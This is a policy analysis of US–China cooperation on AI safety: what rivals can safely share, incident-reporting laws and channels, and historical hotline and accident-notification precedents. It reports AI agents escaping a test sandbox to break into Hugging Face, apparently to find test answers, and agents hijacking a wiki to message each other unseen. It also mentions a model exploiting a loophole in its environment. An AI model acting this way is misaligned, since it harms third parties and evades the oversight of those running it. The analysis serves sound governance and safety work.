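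They judged that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification and shared protocols than on infrastructure or evaluations. Rivals who draft protocols, meaning written procedures and standards, mostly set down what both already know, so neither has to reveal much. These protocols include a common definition of an AI incident and rules on how serious an incident must be before someone reports it, what the report should include and who should receive it. The November agenda that Yuyuan Tantian proposed for the incident channel consists largely of such questions.

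Verification research could, for example, find a way to confirm how much computing power a developer used to train a model. Checking a claim the other side has already made usually reveals less than an open search would. But an inspector in a data centre could still learn about its chips and security, and a hidden flaw in the checking equipment could let a state fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the equipment in the open and paying people who find flaws in it.

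A rival could use shared infrastructure, such as software tools and computing clusters, to build stronger models. Sharing evaluations, which test what a model can do, could also help a rival. Testers have to draw out a model's best performance to find the worst it can do, and the same techniques can improve a product. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and some developers then built the instruction into their reasoning models. A good test of a dangerous skill also lets anyone who wants that skill measure their progress. Tests for false or biased answers carry much less of this risk.

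This ranking puts the Brookings plan to have officials compare tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons in one of the hardest fields, and agreeing on what counts as an incident in one of the easiest. But Bucknall and colleagues compared only the risks, not the benefits, and a test that stops a freely available Chinese model from helping someone make a biological weapon could justify the United States taking a good deal of risk. They also ranked the fields by judgement, in early 2025, without measuring how much any past exchange had helped a rival. Two of them work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the IDAIS dialogues, so their caution about evaluations does not come from hostility to cooperation.

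In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union, its main enemy, basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets, but AI safeguards can be harder to separate from the models they protect. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings steer a model's training, made models safer and also improved their performance.

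### Taking without giving

Some American politicians would ban all joint AI work with China. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill to bar Americans from AI research and development with Chinese organisations, arguing that money and data flowing into Chinese AI would be used against the United States. The ban would presumably cover safety research too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants China's cooperation on safety but shares part of the worry. In a September 2026 essay that Lim and Kok quote, he wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Anyone who believes this has to count anything that narrows the American lead as a drawback, even if it also makes Chinese models safer.

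These critics' main example comes from September, when three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of distillation, or training one model on another's answers. The agencies named the American model that each firm had allegedly targeted and described how the firms routed their requests and shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk. According to *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026), they also called distillation the core of how these companies build their models. China's foreign ministry replied that the country's AI was the result of self-reliance. Stan points out that the ministry did not answer the specific allegations and neither, as far as is publicly known, did the companies. This is not an admission, since governments rarely answer such documents point by point, but it means that detailed allegations have met only a general denial.

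Closing the incident channel would not stop distillation, because customers can collect a model's answers without it. The accusation matters more as evidence of how Chinese firms might treat other information. If it is true, they could also take a test method that American experts shared for safety and use it to train a stronger model, though they could not use a bare warning that way.

Former US officials reply that Washington would learn things too. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said at an Asia Society event in July that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going". *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) reports that Chu also asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This is a good argument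 for an American audience, but it is alarming to a Chinese one. If Washington treats the dialogue as a source of intelligence, Chinese officials have reason to send poorly informed delegates who will disclose little.

If Beijing did demand concessions for taking part, it would most likely ask for access to advanced chips. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls US export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in September that the talks had excluded these controls, and China agreed to the channel a few days later anyway. It could still raise the controls when the two sides negotiate what each must disclose, or stop answering when Washington tightens them again.

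### Beijing's objections

Chinese officials suspect that much Western talk about AI safety is meant to hold China back, and Amodei's September essay shows why. He called for a worldwide slowdown in work on the most advanced AI, which would need China's cooperation, but he also said that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies as large as possible and defended export controls on chips. China's foreign ministry responded with a warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, described AI as a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing will not put at risk after spending years catching up.

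A Chinese official could apply the same suspicion to incident reports. Washington would receive them, and it also decides which chips Chinese companies may buy. If Beijing reported that a Chinese model had escaped and broken into foreign networks, it would reveal that the model could do this, and Washington could cite the report when it next tightened its controls. Beijing sees the same motive in warnings from American allies. In November, after reports that Britain's cyber agency had called China highly likely to use AI often for hacking by 2028, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning accused Britain of using old complaints about cyberattacks to suppress China's AI. She said countries should make new rules on AI and cybersecurity under the United Nations, according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026).

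The two governments also disagree about what needs protecting. In September, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published a list of six AI risks that began with threats to political, institutional and ideological security. Martin (2026) reported in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen also named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a leap in hacking ability, but did not claim that anyone had used them against China. If a chatbot spread political rumours, Chen's ministry could treat it as a serious incident, while an American official might consider it free speech. An American agency that helped to trace the source might then be helping to silence someone.

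Some people in the Chinese industry doubt that their models are advanced enough to be dangerous in the way Americans describe. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) quotes Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggesting that Chinese developers may need to speed up before they can "also feel the risks". But signs of those risks have already appeared in China. Thorbecke cites a test in which Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its closed environment, and a paper in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and his co-authors warn that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy". In September China published the third edition of its AI safety framework, which covers autonomous agents, cyber threats from advanced models and AI that improves itself. The researcher Gabriel Wagner told journalists that Amodei and the Chinese government had more in common on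 safety than people might assume.

Beijing's objection is therefore stronger against foreign inspectors or a slowdown on American terms than against a voluntary warning line. China accepted the channel in the same month that it rejected Amodei's plan, which suggests that its leaders see the difference.

### Sharing among allies

Governments that distrust a rival this much could share with friendly ones instead. Ten members tried this, without China, when they founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States was the first chair. In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. The new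 name dropped the word "safety", as the United States had done earlier that year when it turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The Network's main joint work is testing. Its first pilot exercise used software from two members, Britain (Inspect) and Singapore (Moonshot), and later exercises covered several languages and AI agents. The British and American institutes also tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its release. Such tests can require privileged access to an unreleased model, which Bucknall and colleagues consider one of the riskier things to give a rival. Allies can therefore cooperate on testing, where rivals would find cooperation hardest.

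The most sensitive information goes to a smaller group of countries. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that news of the encryption weaknesses reached Britain through intelligence channels, and that Australian agencies joined American and British ones in urging a faster move to new encryption. All three countries belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, but most of the Network's members do not. A government that favours sharing with allies still has to decide which allies to include.

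Allies can probably get much of the benefit of sharing test methods and results without including China. American companies build many of the strongest models, and friendly governments can test most of the Chinese ones without Beijing's help because the developers publish them. CAISI did this with DeepSeek's models in 2025. But testing a published model reveals little about what went wrong inside the company that built it, or about stronger systems it has not released.

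Telling allies is a poor substitute for telling a rival when an incident is under way. If an American agent were attacking Chinese hospitals, telling Britain would not stop China from mistaking the attack for an act of the US government. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of an unreleased model, the Chinese government would be far more likely than Britain or Japan to know first. The Network might still help indirectly, because its members could agree on classifications that the United States then offered to China. Singapore would be a natural intermediary because it belongs to the Network and is not a US treaty ally. Dong's proposal for joint scientific work on testing already includes Singapore.

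### What the companies share

Much of this information belongs to companies, which have their own small groups for sharing it. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum had six members, all of them American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. That month they agreed to tell one another about weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities specific to advanced AI. The agreement covers some information that a government would hesitate to send to Beijing, and it shows that fierce competitors will share such information when they have the same legal system and fear the same attackers.

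In the encryption case, Anthropic and OpenAI approached the US government first, and they urged everyone else to change encryption, noting that "American labs are not the only research labs". The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's safety framework says the company aims to inform "appropriate government authorities" if one of its models reaches a dangerous level of ability that the company cannot adequately control. The phrase could cover a foreign government but does not commit the company to telling one.

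Chinese developers publish most of their models, and in that respect they reveal more than their American competitors. They are also willing to report flaws. Shanghai AI Laboratory said in November that its model had found weaknesses in three of the proposed Chinese encryption standards, and that it had notified the designers. Seventeen Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments in 2024, but a Chinese government think tank drew these up for Chinese firms, and they create no link to American ones.

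Thorbecke argues that companies and researchers in the two countries should exchange information more directly, because regulators may struggle to keep up with the technology. According to Stanciuc, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported before the September talks that Washington intended to ask laboratories on both sides to share information about threats. The published agreement includes no such provision.

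The Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 alongside Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The signatories promised to work towards sharing information, and to give trusted parties, including their home governments, details they could not publish. Eight months later the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its trade blacklist, so an American company might now need a licence to send it unpublished technical details.

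## Whether warnings would be comparable, honest and on time

A government can warn a rival about an AI incident only if it knows what happened, and it usually has to learn that from the company that built the system. The rules that require companies to report are new, and governments wrote them for their own regulators rather than for foreign ones. Even a well-informed government may choose not to warn its rival, or the rival may not answer. Older warning systems for accidents at sea, in the air and at nuclear plants offer some evidence about when these failures happen.

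### What companies have to report

The OECD has published the closest equivalent to an international form for AI incidents. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025), Perset, Aranda and Rispal narrowed 88 possible criteria from four databases and classification schemes to 29. Only seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's part in the event, who is reporting it, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The severity scale starts at "hazard", so the form can also be used for near misses.

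The OECD framework makes the date, the country, the name of the system and its developer optional. A government could therefore send a rival a valid report that revealed almost nothing and left out the details a government under attack would need. Elmgren and Koh suggest that Washington and Beijing draw on the framework for a notification template. The two governments would have to make the date and place compulsory, and probably drop the optional field for steps to reproduce the incident, which could amount to instructions for an attack. Beijing may prefer to negotiate its own form, because China is not an OECD member and the OECD paper lists no contributors from Chinese institutions.

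The OECD also runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which finds incidents in widely read news outlets. It can only record what journalists have learned, and it probably misses more in countries where they cannot publish freely. The OECD plans to let people submit reports directly. A developer, unlike a journalist, can check its own logs to see what the system did and what instructions it had. The G7 has a reporting scheme for developers of advanced AI, but companies use it to describe how they manage risk in general, not to report particular incidents.

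Civil-society databases have a similar weakness. The best known, the AI Incident Database, accepts public submissions, and most of its leading contributors come from civil society. Wei and Heim (2025) found in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that such databases lack industry and government support and often lack details that would help prevent similar incidents.

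*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes mandatory reports for specified incidents, voluntary reports for others, and a simple way for the public to report incidents, all in a standard format. An independent board would investigate the most serious cases. CSET points to American healthcare, where voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

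A recent case supports listening to outsiders. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to each other. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, this went on for two months, and outside researchers discovered it before OpenAI or any regulator did. A government that relied only on OpenAI's reports could not have warned a rival about it during that time.

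The mandatory rules differ in what they cover and how quickly a company must act.

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (the most powerful general-purpose models) | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, and 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
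| California, SB 53 | Injury or death from a stolen or uncontrolled model; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same incidents as in California | 72 hours, from January 2027 |
| China, generative AI rules (2023) | Illegal content | No fixed number of days |
| China, cybersecurity incident rules (2025) | Attacks or failures that seriously damage a network or its data | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most other networks |

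Article 73 covers AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and medical devices. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the EU's duties for some of these systems to December 2027 and for others to August 2028, so the article will probably have little practical effect before then. Article 55 matters more for the incident channel because it covers the models that the US and Chinese governments worry about. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that under the voluntary code the first report must describe the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. An analysis of the root cause can follow.

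The American and Chinese rules barely overlap. California requires developers to report incidents, in most cases only those involving physical injury. China's 2023 rules focus on what chatbots say, and its cybersecurity rules require whoever runs the damaged network to report. In the invented case of the escaped agent, the Chinese hospital would have to tell Chinese authorities within hours. The American developer might have 15 days to tell California, and no general federal law would require it to tell the federal government. Chinese officials could therefore know about the attack for two weeks before the developer had to tell any American official what caused it.

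*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, proposes a common definition of serious incidents and a reporting window of about 72 hours. These would narrow the gap considerably. But 72 hours is still slow for an attack that can be over in an afternoon, so a company would have to send a first alert before it understood what had gone wrong.

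### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack with their usual safety filters off. Agents built on those models escaped the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing only days later. Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged responsibility on 21 July.

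California's law did not require a report. At a legislative hearing in August, Jonathan Snow of the governor's emergency office said the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to the news site Mission Local. Three of the four categories in the law's definition of a reportable incident require actual injury or enormous damage, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, but only if this demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think the risk condition is the hardest to meet. New York and Illinois copied the definition, so their laws have the same gap.

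EU law comes closer: Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the break-in was reportable, and note that OpenAI told the European Commission's AI Office about it. They warn that future incidents may not be reportable. One reason, as The Next Web points out, is that Article 55 applies once a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI attributed this attack mainly to a research model it had never released. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt about models that escape during testing.

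The AI Office found the documents that OpenAI had volunteered insufficient and formally requested more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews story. OpenAI filed an incident report about the German wiki, but the Commission would not say when. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). If one company under one law handles three incidents this differently, Chinese and American incident counts are unlikely to be comparable soon.

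If the agents had broken into a Chinese platform instead, Washington would have had nothing to send on the first day, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. The Chinese company would have seen a fast, automated attack from abroad, and Beijing would have had several days to draw its own conclusions. A channel only for warnings would have gone unused during the most dangerous part of the episode. If Beijing could also have used it to ask "Is this yours?", the US government could at least have asked the leading laboratories to check their tests.

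Once OpenAI had made the connection, Washington could send much the same warning as in the invented case, that a company's AI system and not the government was behind the attack. It could add the dates, whether the agents had stopped and what data they had reached. It would hold back the unreleased model's test scores, the design of OpenAI's monitoring and, at least until the software's makers had fixed the flaws, how the agents had escaped.

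Beijing might not believe the part about the government. The best evidence would be the agents' own records, but these would also reveal a lot about the unreleased model, and even friendly investigators got only restricted access to them. OpenAI let the American research groups METR and Redwood Research examine the case, but only for the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well the company had responded. Chinese officials could hardly expect more access, so a first warning would have to rest on facts the victim can check in its own systems.

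If American regulators received more detailed reports, Washington would have more to choose from when deciding what to share. Arnold and Llerena note that existing US state laws require little more than a date and a short summary. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), California may pass its reports to the federal government and exempts them from public-records requests. The reports could therefore reach whoever runs the incident channel. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, want government to make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents.

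### Reporting without punishment

Companies also need a reason to be honest. Aviation has handled this better than most industries, and it learned from a failure to share a warning. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

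In 1976 NASA began collecting confidential reports from pilots and air traffic controllers. It removes the names before it shares the lessons. The scheme works because NASA has no power to punish anyone and because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. Wei and Heim write that the FAA now runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers, and they cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between airliners and wildlife reach the FAA's reporting systems.

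Wei and Heim conclude that one system can rarely serve both learning and punishment, because people who expect a fine will not volunteer their mistakes. AI companies have reason to expect punishment. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in publicly, and in November California's attorney general sued it over the lack of safeguards behind the attack, as LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports. The suit may well be justified, but other companies will have noticed that OpenAI was sued after disclosing the incident. The European Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal is not sure this will hold in practice.

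Anonymity would also protect AI companies less than it protects pilots. Thousands of crews fly similar aircraft, but only a few laboratories have models as capable as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, so a report without a name would often still identify its sender. Mandatory reporting partly solves this because it removes the disadvantage of reporting first. That may be one reason OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, a request reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

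The United States and China have no third body to remove names from the reports they exchange, as NASA does for US aviation reports. Each would be reporting to a government that can punish it, for example with export controls. They could still share lessons from several cases combined, since a summary of ten cases of AI systems escaping test environments would embarrass nobody in particular, but a warning about an attack under way cannot be made anonymous this way.

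### Calls that went unanswered

The record of US–China hotlines is poor. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, China did not answer Washington's calls on the leaders' hotline, and Bill Clinton reached Jiang Zemin only about a week later. Calls went unanswered again in April 2001, according to Elmgren and Koh, when a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days.

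The Defense Telephone Link, which connects the two defence ministries and needs 48 hours' notice, did no better. China did not use it when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, or when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. China had not formally suspended the link in either case, but in 2022 it cancelled several related military talks, which made the link useless in practice.

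In each crisis Beijing was angry or had not yet settled on its position, and it refused to talk to show displeasure or gain time, not because the equipment failed. An AI incident could easily produce the same reaction. If an American AI agent shut down a Chinese hospital, the Chinese official on duty might not be allowed to answer a call from Washington.

Elmgren and Koh hope that civilian agencies would keep talking when armed forces stop. These cases support that hope only weakly, because the calls of 1999 and 2001 went through the leaders' hotline rather than a military one. Elmgren and Koh's advice to use the channel regularly outside emergencies seems sounder. So does putting the essential facts in writing, because a hospital's engineers can block a list of hostile addresses even if their government refuses to acknowledge the message.

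Talks on safety at sea have done somewhat better. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union, whose navies sailed the same oceans and wanted to avoid collisions, agreed on rules to stop their warships and aircraft from harassing one another. The navies met every year to review incidents, even during some of the worst years of the Cold War, and naval historians generally credit the agreement with reducing dangerous encounters.

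The United States and China signed a weaker agreement in 1998, which provides for regular consultations on maritime safety. They added rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014 and 2015. China has cancelled or skipped the consultations when relations were bad, as in 2020 and 2022, but they resumed in April 2024. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade.

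Beijing mainly objects to American forces operating so close to its coast at all, and Chinese officers see rules that make those operations safer as a way of accepting them. An escaped AI agent is closer to the Soviet case, since neither government wants one loose. But if Beijing came to see the testing of powerful hacking models as the real offence, it might treat American warnings the way it treats those safety rules.

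### Nuclear accidents and cyberattacks

The strongest precedent for quick warnings between rivals is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which came out of the Soviet cover-up of Chernobyl. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Governments adopted the convention five months later. It requires a country to notify "forthwith" any states that an accident may affect, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and to tell them what happened, when and where. The Soviet Union, the United States and China all joined.

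Governments quickly agreed to a convention requiring them to report nuclear accidents because Chernobyl had shown that they could not keep one secret. Radiation crosses borders and foreign instruments can measure it, so a country that hides an accident delays its discovery by a couple of days at most. Reporting an accident also reveals little about how to build a reactor. However, the convention leaves reporting of weapons accidents voluntary, and countries do not always admit even civilian ones. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that a plant there was responsible.

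Other countries can detect only some AI incidents for themselves. A victim can often see that something has attacked its network, as Hugging Face did, but software leaves nothing like a radioactive plume that leads back to its source. If a laboratory catches an agent before it escapes, the incident leaves no trace abroad. A duty to notify would therefore work best for attacks that a foreign government would notice anyway, and worst for near misses.

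Governments have also set up hotlines for cyberattacks, with less success. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to exchange warnings through their existing nuclear risk centres and a direct phone line. In October 2016 the Obama administration used this system to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. The message arrived, but it was an accusation against its recipient, and it resolved nothing. The United States and China agreed on a hotline for cybercrime cases in 2015, as part of a dialogue that appears to have lapsed after 2017.

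A cyber hotline fails when the state at the other end is the suspected attacker, which is a good reason for the IAPS design to keep attacks by states out of the AI channel. Unlike most cyberattacks, an AI incident can be an accident that the government sending the warning did not want and has good reason to explain.

### Military systems that act on their own

Armed forces may face the same problem with drones and uncrewed ships. In December 2016 a Chinese navy vessel seized an American underwater glider that was collecting ocean data off the Philippines, and returned it five days later. The glider had no crew to explain what it was doing or object over the radio. A more autonomous machine could do something neither its commander nor the other side expected.

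In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the naval agreement of 1972. States would agree on how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near one another, how to signal what they are doing, and how to clear up incidents afterwards. They could also keep such systems out of especially sensitive areas.

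The naval model does not transfer completely. The 1972 rules addressed captains, who could use their judgement and talk to each other. Programmers would have to write equivalent rules into the machines, and each side would want some assurance that the other had done so, without revealing how its own weapons choose what to do. A state could also provoke a rival deliberately and then blame the software. Regular meetings to review incidents would make that excuse harder to repeat, because officers could compare each unexplained "malfunction" with the last. If both armed forces want such rules, the memorandum on military crisis communications that the two sides agreed in September to sign would be a natural place to start.
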